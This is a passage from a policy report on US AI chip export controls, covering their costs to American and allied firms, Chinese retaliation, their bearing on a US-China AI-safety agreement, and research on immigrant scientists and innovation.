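American makers of chipmaking equipment were at greater risk than Nvidia, because they did not have AI companies waiting to buy what they could no longer sell to China. Lam Research expected the October 2022 rule to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But Chinese factories then bought large numbers of the machines they could still get, and China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 26 per cent in the year to June 2023 to 42 per cent in the following year. Some of those purchases were probably stockpiling, so they may only have postponed part of the loss.

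### Suppliers of blacklisted companies

The most careful measurement of costs concerns the Entity List and two related BIS lists. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified 732 Chinese organisations on these lists and used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They first studied how the suppliers' share prices reacted to 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. For each supplier, they predicted daily returns from movements in the wider market and added up the differences:

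cumulative abnormal return = Σ (actual return − predicted return)

Within 20 days, the average supplier's shares lost 2.5 per cent, or $857 million in market value, relative to the prediction. Across the 156 suppliers, the loss totals about $130 billion. Crosignani and colleagues also compared suppliers' accounts with those of other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after a listing.

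| Outcome | Change after BIS listed a Chinese customer |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

The suppliers did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the ones they lost. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. American companies therefore lost more business from a listing than the rule prohibited.

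This is strong evidence that blacklisting a customer hurts its suppliers, but weak evidence about AI chips. The share-price data end in 2022, when the chip rules had barely begun, and few of the suppliers sold a product as scarce as AI chips. For most of their results from company accounts, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 listings because the supplier's shares had fallen further after a later listing of the same customer. This may make the average harm look larger, though the results were similar but less precise with those listings included. Adding the $130 billion to the lost profits would count some losses twice, because share prices already reflect the profits investors expect.

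### Has research suffered?

Lost sales matter to the public mainly because chip companies pay for research out of revenue. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that American companies could become less competitive over time as Chinese rivals take their market share and the income that funds new technology. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so each extra sale contributes a lot towards the next design.

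ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates how large this effect could be. American companies sold about $77 billion of chips to China in 2024, and the American industry spent 17.7 per cent of its revenue on research. If all those sales stopped, research would fall by

0.177 × $77 billion ≈ $14 billion a year

or about a quarter. ITIF also projects more than 80,000 fewer jobs in the chip industry. In its mildest case, American companies lose a tenth of their sales to China, which comes to $7.7 billion of revenue and about $1.4 billion of research.

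These are projections for hypothetical policies, and the $14 billion figure assumes a ban on every kind of chip, including memory for phones and sensors for cars. ITIF also assumes that foreign companies pick up every lost sale because the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, but the United States does use that rule for AI chips. Even in ITIF's model, Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while companies in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union would gain $62 billion.

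ITIF assumes that companies spend a constant share of revenue on research, and calls this conservative because they usually cut that share when revenue falls. The assumption is a poor guide to Nvidia, whose revenue rose by 106 per cent between mid-2025 and mid-2026 while its research spending rose by 64 per cent. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia paid shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and buybacks, three times its total operating expenses. With that much spare cash, it has no need to cut research over a few billion dollars of lost sales.

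An older industry projection has proved wrong. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast, for the Semiconductor Industry Association, that the restrictions then in force would cut American companies' share of the world chip market from 48 to 40 per cent within three to five years. The restrictions became much tighter, but the American share in 2024 was 50.4 per cent by ITIF's figures. The AI boom may have hidden some damage.

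In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher looked for signs of such damage. He sorted the 30 companies in a leading chip-industry share index by whether they had told investors that the controls affected them. He then compared their research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each set of controls.

| Increase over the previous two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
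|---|---|---|
| Research spending after Huawei's 2019 listing | about 30% | about 30% |
| Patent filings after Huawei's 2019 listing | 21% | 12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 rule | 68% | 27% |

Patent figures for the second period were not yet available, because patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing. Schumacher does not conclude that the controls helped. The companies affected in 2022 were those selling to AI data centres, so they also gained most from the AI boom. He chose the 30 companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, so the study could have missed some that suffered badly. The results make a collapse in research very unlikely, but affected companies might have spent even more on it without the controls.

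Smaller companies with less cash are more likely to cut research after losing sales. Crosignani and colleagues found that banks made fewer long-term loans to suppliers affected by the controls and charged them higher interest. Nvidia can pay for its research without bank loans, but a small maker of specialised parts may not be able to.

### Macchiavelli and two defenders of the controls

Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, draws a much stronger conclusion from it in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS. He calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" if the United States wants to keep leverage over China. He argues that they take revenue from the companies whose technology they are meant to protect and push China towards independence. He also doubts that subsidies are the remedy, since they may go to inefficient companies such as Intel.

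Navin Girishankar of CSIS and his colleague Matt Borman, who used to help run export controls at the Commerce Department, accept that the controls reduce American companies' sales. But they argue that those companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. They see a greater danger in foreign suppliers replacing American ones, which would help China reach the frontier sooner and then sell its own products worldwide. They therefore want allies to apply the same restrictions.

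The New York Fed study found that foreign companies already supplying the listed Chinese organisations gained revenue after American suppliers had to stop, especially companies based in allied countries. Macchiavelli can take this as a sign that American companies bore the cost of a restriction China could get around, while Girishankar and Borman can take it as a reason to bring allies in. Foreign substitution matters more for chipmaking equipment, which allied companies could sell to China for years after American companies had to stop, than for AI chips, where the foreign direct product rule already binds TSMC.

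Macchiavelli has measured costs, but neither side has measured the security benefit that would justify them. Girishankar and Borman concede that the time gained is valuable "only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate". They also criticise the Trump administration for relaxing chip restrictions in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, and for reportedly granting licences for a share of sales.

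### Chinese retaliation

China first retaliated on a large scale in May 2023, when it barred the American memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure. Micron later decided to stop supplying server chips to China. In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in radar, fast electronics and infrared cameras. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's newly refined gallium and around 60 per cent of its germanium. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS tightened the chip controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States.

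The timing of China's mineral export ban makes its link to the chip controls fairly clear, but the likely cost is modest. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. Like the chip controls, the ban was evaded. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

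China can do far more damage by restricting rare earths, because manufacturers need them for the magnets in electric motors. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, a magnet shortage led Ford to stop production at a Chicago plant for about a week. But China announced the requirement two days after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, so it was mainly a response to the tariffs.

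The next round of retaliation had more mixed causes. On 29 September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, with special scrutiny for buyers making advanced chips. In November both governments suspended these measures for a year as part of a trade truce, and China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Retaliation therefore left the United States somewhat less free to tighten its own rules, in addition to whatever companies lost. A one-year suspension also gives manufacturers little reason to stop paying for other sources of supply.

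### Allies and third countries

Allied companies gain when a rule binds only their American competitors, and lose when it binds them too. ASML gained Chinese business while the Dutch government still allowed its exports. After the Netherlands tightened its rules, ASML expected to lose 10 to 15 per cent of its sales to China in 2024. Heavy buying of older machines more than made up for this at first, as it did at Lam. Tokyo Electron also benefited from the rush, and earned almost half of its revenue in China in early 2024. Both companies could lose more when those orders run out, or if the MATCH Act leads their governments to restrict older machines too.

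South Korea's memory makers lost sales more directly. The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule, and Samsung depended more than SK Hynix on Chinese HBM customers. In July 2025 Samsung blamed American restrictions on AI chips for China for part of a 56 per cent fall in its quarterly operating profit. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the dies it made for Huawei.

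Allied countries can also suffer Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it tightened its equipment controls, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. A year later the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, the day after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. The government cited poor management, so the American rule was at most part of the cause. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to cut car production in North America.

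The November 2026 rule adds costs in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Local cloud companies will lose business while they wait for licences, some of it to American competitors, which can qualify for an exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, among other measures. The rule covers Malaysia even though it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and that may discourage other governments from helping.

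Nvidia's sales figures overstate how much business is at stake in Singapore. Nvidia billed customers there $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, but said the products almost always went elsewhere. American customers accounted for 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre compute it billed to Singapore. The burden of the controls will probably fall mainly on local companies that want to build their own data centres, especially in Malaysia.

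### Rules that change every few months

Designing a chip and arranging its production takes years, but the chip rules usually change much sooner. Nvidia could sell the A800 to China for about a year, and the H20 for little more than that, before each needed a licence. Much of its $4.9 billion in write-offs therefore came from changes to the rules and Beijing's responses, rather than from the controls themselves. A stable rule with the same limits would still have prevented the sales, but it would have left Nvidia with less unsold stock.

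Toolmakers have had similar trouble. Applied Materials estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $710 million in revenue by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, and the government suspended the rule six weeks after issuing it. Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large memory factories in China, received a one-year exemption for American equipment in 2022 and an open-ended one in 2023. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the exemption. It then approved licences for 2026, but the companies have to renew them every year, which makes it hard to plan a factory.

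Short notice helps the government because it gives Chinese companies less time to stockpile. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect. Morrison Foerster notes that parts of the rule surprised many in the industry and will have major implications. Every affected exporter, cloud company and chip factory has to pay lawyers to interpret such a rule. Nobody seems to have added up these bills, which come on top of BIS's much smaller enforcement budget.

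### The costs side by side

| Cost | Size | Certainty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsold H20s and H200s | $4.9 billion, once, less some later sales | Measured | Nvidia; the Treasury through lower tax |
| H20 sales lost by July 2025 | about $10.5 billion | Nvidia's estimate | Nvidia and its suppliers |
| Later lost sales to China | possibly tens of billions a year | Speculative; Beijing is partly responsible | Nvidia, AMD and their suppliers |
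| 25 per cent charge on H200s | about $600 million in the quarter to October 2026 | Rough calculation | Nvidia; the Treasury gains the same amount |
| Blacklisting of Chinese customers up to 2022 | $130 billion of market value; 6.6% fewer employees | Well measured, but not for AI chips | 156 American suppliers and their staff |
| Less chip research | none visible so far; $14 billion a year if all chip sales to China ended | Projection | American chip companies; later, their customers |
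| Ban on gallium and germanium | up to $3.4 billion of output | Model estimate | American manufacturers |
| Rare-earth restrictions | potentially much larger | Real, but mainly a response to tariffs | Manufacturers worldwide |
| Lost sales by allied companies | varies; some gained sales at first | Partly measured | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung, SK Hynix |
| Licences in the five added countries | unknown | Likely, but too recent to measure | Local cloud companies; US relations with their governments |
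| Frequent rule changes | unknown in total | Documented in individual cases | Exporters, chip factories and cloud companies |

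## Do the controls help or hinder an agreement with China on AI risk?

The United States and China have discussed AI risk despite the chip controls, but they have not agreed to limit what either country may build. People whose main worry is an AI catastrophe disagree about whether the controls make such a limit more likely. Some say the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs and push both countries to race. Others say China has more reason to negotiate if it is losing the race, and that a lead gives American developers time for safety work if China refuses. So far Washington has traded chip access mainly for commercial concessions, which may leave it with less to offer in exchange for safety commitments.

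### The case for easing the controls

The feared catastrophe is that a developer builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Someone who thinks this could happen soon might argue against the controls as follows:

1. Governments should pause AI development internationally until they know how to proceed safely.
2. The main obstacle is competition between the United States and China, because each fears that the other will carry on if it stops.
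3. Restricting chips is a hostile act in the field where the two countries most need to trust each other.
4. China will not accept a permanent second place, so any limit has to be the same for both.
5. A larger American lead makes an equal limit harder for Washington to accept, because it would have to give up more.

On this view, the controls make sense only for someone confident that superintelligence would turn out well if Americans built it and badly if the Chinese did. If nobody can control it, the builder's nationality hardly matters. Supporters answer that American developers would probably take more care and give their systems better values.

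China's nuclear diplomacy gives some support to the claim that it would insist on equality. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, the Chinese official in charge of arms control, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. But China has also accepted a limit while it was behind. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, when it had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

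The Cold War record is also mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when they had about 28,000 and 4,000 warheads respectively. They did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A pause in training new models would resemble a test ban more than a missile cap, since each country would keep what it had.

Some opponents also argue that, even if superintelligence is not close, the controls give China less to lose by using force. Governments usually reserve broad trade embargoes for countries they treat as outcasts, often because those countries have attacked someone, and China would already be facing such measures. Supporters reply that countries routinely refuse to sell rivals technology with military uses, such as satellite parts. The strength of that reply depends on whether AI chips are more like satellite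 parts or more like oil, which everyone needs, including armies.

### The case for keeping them

Supporters of the controls compare lifting them now to disarming before signing an arms treaty, because China would have little reason to accept a pause if it had enough chips to race on equal terms. They also argue that the diplomatic damage is already done, because China has resented the controls since 2022 and lifting them would give it the chips without ending that resentment.

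Opponents think easing a hostile measure restores some trust, even if less than never imposing it would have preserved. They point out that China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 Washington was granting China permanent normal trade relations. They also doubt that a lack of leverage is preventing an agreement. The United States has plenty of other ways to pressure China, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed or kept the controls to obtain a pause.

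Part of the disagreement is about which safety plan has a realistic chance. In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four plans by how much political will they require, and chip controls affect each one differently.

| Plan | Who slows down | Likely effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Developers in both countries | Disputed: more leverage, less trust |
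| National lead | American developers, with strong government support | Helpful, because China takes longer to catch up |
| Company lead | One leading developer that takes the risk seriously | Helpful only if its nearest competitor is Chinese |
| No real slowdown | Nobody, though a few employees work on safety | Small |

One proposal is for the United States to first offer China a common framework on AI risk and say openly that the controls will last only as long as China refuses it. If China refused, the United States would rely on its lead in AI instead. This would give the controls a clear purpose, much as sanctions on Russia are tied to its invasion of Ukraine.

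The usual reply is that nobody outside the White House can choose the order in which plans are tried, so a researcher or campaigner has to support policies without knowing which plan the government will follow. If an agreement is unlikely and easing the controls would barely improve its chances, then easing them mostly damages the fallback plans. An opponent of the controls has to believe either that an agreement is fairly likely or that the controls seriously reduce its chances.

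### How much time does a lead buy?

A lead lets American developers slow down for as long as it takes China to catch up. By the earlier estimates, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months, and the controls on chip sales account for one to three and a half of those months. A seven-month lead is enough for extra testing before a release, but not for a research programme that takes years. Only an agreement could provide that much time, unless the lead grows much longer.

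The lead might last somewhat longer than seven months, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. But American developers would also have to slow down together. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, Anthropic can spend only a month on safety before it loses first place, however far behind China is. The controls don't reduce this competition between American companies, so the plan also needs a US government willing to restrain them.

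The Trump administration has shown little interest in giving up some of America's AI lead in exchange for a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the administration sees the lead itself as protection, it has no obvious reason to make that trade.

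### Would China accept less than equality?

A simple model shows why the two camps need different things to be true of China. Suppose that whoever wins the race gains W and the loser gains nothing, that China wins with probability p, and that racing costs each country r in expected harm from a catastrophe. Racing is then worth

pW − r to China, and (1 − p)W − r to the United States

If an agreement is worth S to the two countries together, they can divide it so that both gain whenever

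S > W − 2r

The probability p has dropped out, so in this model the controls affect who gets the better terms but not whether a worthwhile agreement exists. That changes if the terms have to be equal, because the country that expects to win may then prefer to race.

If W = 100, r = 20, S = 80 and each country has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 30 to each and an equal agreement is worth 40, so both would sign. If the controls cut China's chance to 20 per cent, racing is worth nothing to China and 60 to the United States. The United States would then refuse an equal agreement, but both countries would still gain from one worth 65 to the United States and 15 to China.

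The leverage argument therefore depends on China accepting unequal terms when it is losing. The argument for easing depends on China refusing unequal terms but being willing to stop on equal ones. Someone who thinks China would refuse or cheat on any terms should rely on the US lead rather than on an agreement.

The numbers are invented, but they also show how much the perceived danger matters. If r is 60 instead of 20, racing is worth only 20 to the United States even with its advantage, and the equal agreement is attractive again. Distrust makes an agreement less attractive, because a government that expects the other to cheat puts a lower value on S.

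The controls also give Washington leverage only if Beijing believes it is losing. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They expected further American curbs to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Chinese leaders may privately think otherwise, but if they share this view, the controls give them little reason to make concessions.

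### What have the two governments agreed?

| Date | American chip policy | Official contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | BIS tightens the controls | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks |
| May 2024 | The tighter controls remain in force | Officials meet in Geneva |
| November to December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons |
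| 2025 | The government blocks the H20, releases it and promises the H200 | No official talks devoted to AI |
| May to September 2026 | BIS licenses H200 sales | The governments start a dialogue and agree on a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

Beijing has asked for relief from the controls throughout this period. On 18 October 2023, a day after BIS announced the tighter rule, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain. Xi complained to Biden about export controls that November, and Chinese officials did so again in Geneva. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted Washington to relax its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal.

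The Geneva meeting is the best evidence that the controls hinder an agreement, but the controls were not the only problem there. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a reason for the mismatch. China seems to have regarded the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, a role climate talks once played, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

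China sometimes breaks off security talks over an unrelated dispute, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not done so over chip rules. After BIS issued the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen that week, which he had never done for a foreign leader (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

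The US and China revived talks in 2026 after the US loosened the controls, but fear of AI itself may have mattered more. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April the turning point. Anthropic said the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released publicly. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in Beijing the next month.

All these agreements required little of either country, so they are weak evidence about whether the two would agree to a pause. China and the United States each had their own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither gave anything up by saying so. The dialogue covers testing methods and warnings about serious incidents, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development. As of mid-November, officials had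 not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, but has not publicly offered to limit China's development of it. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington has not offered a pause, so nobody can tell how China would respond to one.

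### Trading away the lever

The United States has repeatedly used chip rules to bargain over trade. In May 2025 BIS restricted sales of chip design software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction as part of a deal in which China would speed up exports of rare earths. When the administration allowed sales of the H20 to China that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the same deal, and Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip. The Financial Times reported soon afterwards that the administration had frozen new technology restrictions to protect the trade talks. Washington also asked for a share of the revenue from H200 sales.

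Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. If Beijing can get H200s by letting Nvidia pay a 25 per cent charge, it has no reason to accept limits on its AI in exchange for them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a safety agreement. Washington could threaten to cut off supply again, but Chinese companies would keep the chips they had already imported, and China could retaliate as it did with rare earths.

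This kind of bargaining also makes it harder to convince Beijing that a future offer is about safety. Chinese officials already say that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's industry. If Washington lifts a restriction in return for magnets or money, those officials have better grounds for saying so. They also have more reason to expect that Washington would reimpose a restriction lifted under a safety agreement in the next trade dispute.

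The same officials now handle trade and AI safety. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side in the September 2026 talks. China's commerce ministry says the talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). This arrangement could make it easier to exchange chips for safety measures, but it could also tempt negotiators to give up a safety demand for a tariff cut, especially with the trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027.

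MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks and reject any exchange of better chips for Chinese restraint. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, would also keep them out of the talks, though he hopes for agreements that put some limits on China's AI and modest ones on America's. Separating the subjects protects the talks from trade disputes, but it also means the United States cannot offer to lift the controls in return for a limit on AI. The controls can then help only by strengthening the American position.

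Washington also cannot bargain with chips that Beijing does not want. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips. Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and remote access would be better bargaining assets, and Washington has not yet traded any of them away. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell exports would stop a president from selling those chips for a trade concession, but it would also stop a president from offering them for a safety agreement unless Congress changed the law.

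## What does attracting researchers do for a country's AI?

Skilled immigrants usually increase invention in the country they move to, and the effect is large when leading scientists arrive in a field or stop coming. Economists have stronger evidence of this for patents than for AI, where the best evidence is about jobs. The United States employed more than half of the world's elite AI researchers in 2022, but its intake of new foreign students has since fallen by about 30 per cent in two years. China educates more of the leading researchers than any other country, and more of them now stay to work there.

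### What a government can do, and how long it takes

| Measure | American example | Time until it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting named experts | O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability" | Weeks to months |
| Keeping foreign graduates | Optional Practical Training (OPT), up to three years of work after a science degree | Months |
| Temporary work visas | H-1B, for jobs that need specialised knowledge | About half a year from the lottery to the first day of work |
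| Permanent residence | Employment-based green cards | One or two years, but more than a decade for many Indians |
| Training at home | Doctoral places and grants | Five or six years for a doctorate |
| Research funding | National Science Foundation grants | About eight years from a paper to a patent |

The last figure comes from *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, in which Esposito (2026) traced citations from papers funded by the National Science Foundation to the nearest patent. AI ideas can spread much faster. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Six of the Transformer paper's eight authors were born outside the United States, as Kraus (2025) notes in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*.

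Companies do most of the recruiting of individual experts. Meta reportedly offered one Australian researcher pay that could exceed $1 billion over six years, while Britain's entire Global Talent Fund is £54 million. A government can do more by admitting such people quickly and letting them stay.

The United States is slow to grant researchers permanent residence. It issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' families, and normally gives applicants from any one country no more than 7 per cent of them, or about 9,800. Applicants from India and China therefore wait much longer than others with the same qualifications. Kraus estimates that these two countries account for about a third of elite AI researchers. In a 2021 survey, 69 per cent of AI researchers in the United States said that visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good research.

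### When scientists arrive, and when they stop coming

The number of immigrants in leading laboratories does not measure what they add, because immigrants tend to move to places that are already doing well, and someone else might have filled their jobs if they had not come. Economists therefore look for events that led scientists to move for reasons unrelated to American demand for them.

In April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from German universities, and many of the chemists among them eventually settled in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés might have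 chosen the United States because their fields were already growing there, so Moser and colleagues repeated the comparison using the fields of all dismissed chemists, wherever they had gone. They again found a substantial increase. The increase in patenting came mainly from new researchers entering these fields rather than from established inventors becoming more productive.

Congress did the opposite in the 1920s, when it set quotas that sharply reduced immigration from eastern and southern Europe. *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (Moser and Shmuel San, 2020) uses biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists to find the fields in which immigrants from those regions had worked. It estimates that the quotas kept more than a thousand scientists out of the United States over three decades. After the quotas, American scientists produced about two-thirds fewer additional patents in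 those fields than in the fields of other scientists.

Newcomers can also displace researchers already in the country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose subfields overlapped with Soviet strengths then published less. Universities had a limited number of mathematics posts, so hiring one person often meant not hiring another. AI companies have been expanding quickly, which makes this kind of displacement less likely.

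The broadest measurement for recent decades is by Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*. Americans born in the country usually receive a Social Security number as children, so someone who receives one as an adult is probably an immigrant. Bernstein and colleagues used this to identify immigrants among nearly 880,000 people who patented inventions between 1990 and 2016, a sample size given in SIEPR's *A new look at immigrants’ outsize contribution to innovation in the US*. Immigrants were 16 per cent of the inventors and produced 23 per cent of the output, measured by patents, citations and economic value. The average immigrant inventor therefore produced about 1.6 times as much as the average native-born one:

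(23 / 16) ÷ (77 / 84) ≈ 1.6

In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists attribute about 30 per cent of this gap in patenting to immigrants choosing to live in productive counties and work on fast-moving technologies.

Bernstein and colleagues estimated how much inventors help their collaborators by looking at how much the collaborators invented after an inventor died young. If they invented less, they had lost help that was hard to replace. Their output fell much more when the inventor who died was an immigrant. Counting this help as well as immigrants' own patents, the researchers credit immigrants with 36 per cent of American innovation. The country might lose less than that if immigrants stopped coming, because companies would fill some of the vacancies with other people.

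### Immigration and AI jobs

Hanson (2021), in *Immigration and Regional Specialization in AI*, studied American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 2000 to 2018. The study found that foreign-born workers accounted for 55 per cent of the growth in AI-related jobs.

That figure does not show that immigration caused the growth, because engineers also move to places where jobs are already multiplying. Hanson therefore predicted how many college-educated immigrants each zone would gain from settlement patterns that existed at the start:

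predicted gain in zone z = Σ (zone z's initial share of immigrants from country c × growth in immigrants from c elsewhere in the United States)

If a zone started with 5 per cent of the Indian graduates in the United States, and the number of Indian graduates in the rest of the country grew by 400,000, the formula predicts 20,000 more for that zone. It then adds up the predictions for all countries of origin. A local boom that attracts Indian engineers does not change the prediction.

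Zones with a larger predicted gain became more specialised in AI-related work, and the whole increase came from foreign-born workers. The effect on native-born workers was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so immigrants seem neither to have displaced them nor to have drawn more of them into the field. The chemists of the 1930s, by contrast, did draw native-born workers into their field, though Hanson counted jobs rather than inventions.

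The result has some limits. The Census Bureau publishes employment by broad occupation, so Hanson's "AI-related" jobs include a lot of ordinary software work. Zones where many engineers from India and China lived in 2000 may also have grown for other reasons, such as having the right companies. The method also compares places within the United States, so if an immigrant chooses San Jose over Boston, San Jose becomes more specialised without any gain for the country.

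Hanson thought in 2021 that computing power had become plentiful and that a shortage of skilled workers was more likely to limit AI. Language models have changed that, and compute is now scarce in both countries, so an extra researcher may have to compete with colleagues for chips.

Researchers also seem to benefit the area around them. *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* (Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen, 2024) found that AI jobs grew more slowly in places farther from centres of AI research. Distance to where people wrote AI papers mattered more than distance to where they patented. State borders explained a fifth of the effect, perhaps because people are less likely to move across them and take unwritten knowledge along.

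### What did the H-1B limits do?

American companies hire foreign engineers mainly through the H-1B visa. The law caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and some research institutes are exempt from the cap. When employers ask for more visas than the cap allows, the government holds a lottery.

In 2004 the annual cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, compared multinational companies that depended heavily on the visa with those that did not. The dependent companies hired more people at their foreign branches, especially in Canada, India and China. They hired about 0.4 employees abroad for each visa they failed to get. The most international companies hired about 0.9, so for them the cap mostly changed where people worked.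 It matters a great deal for American AI whether those jobs go to Canada or China.

The best evidence against a large effect on invention comes from the H-1B lotteries, which distribute visas at random. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won and lost in the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. An extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a moderate increase. The new worker largely replaced someone else the company would have employed. The paper also found some evidence that the extra visas lowered average pay and raised profits.

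Random assignment makes this study more convincing than most of the others, but its sample is unusual because it includes only companies that applied late. In those years, the government held a lottery only among applications that arrived on the day the cap filled up. Later studies of other companies and lotteries are more favourable to the visa. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner (2022) found that start-ups that were luckier in the lottery were more likely to get venture capital and later patented more.

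The studies are easier to reconcile if the benefit depends on who comes. The German chemists were leading scientists, while many H-1B workers do routine programming for companies that rarely patent anything. If so, a country that wants better AI research would gain little from raising the visa cap for everyone and much more from choosing people by ability.

### Can American inventors do without foreign science?

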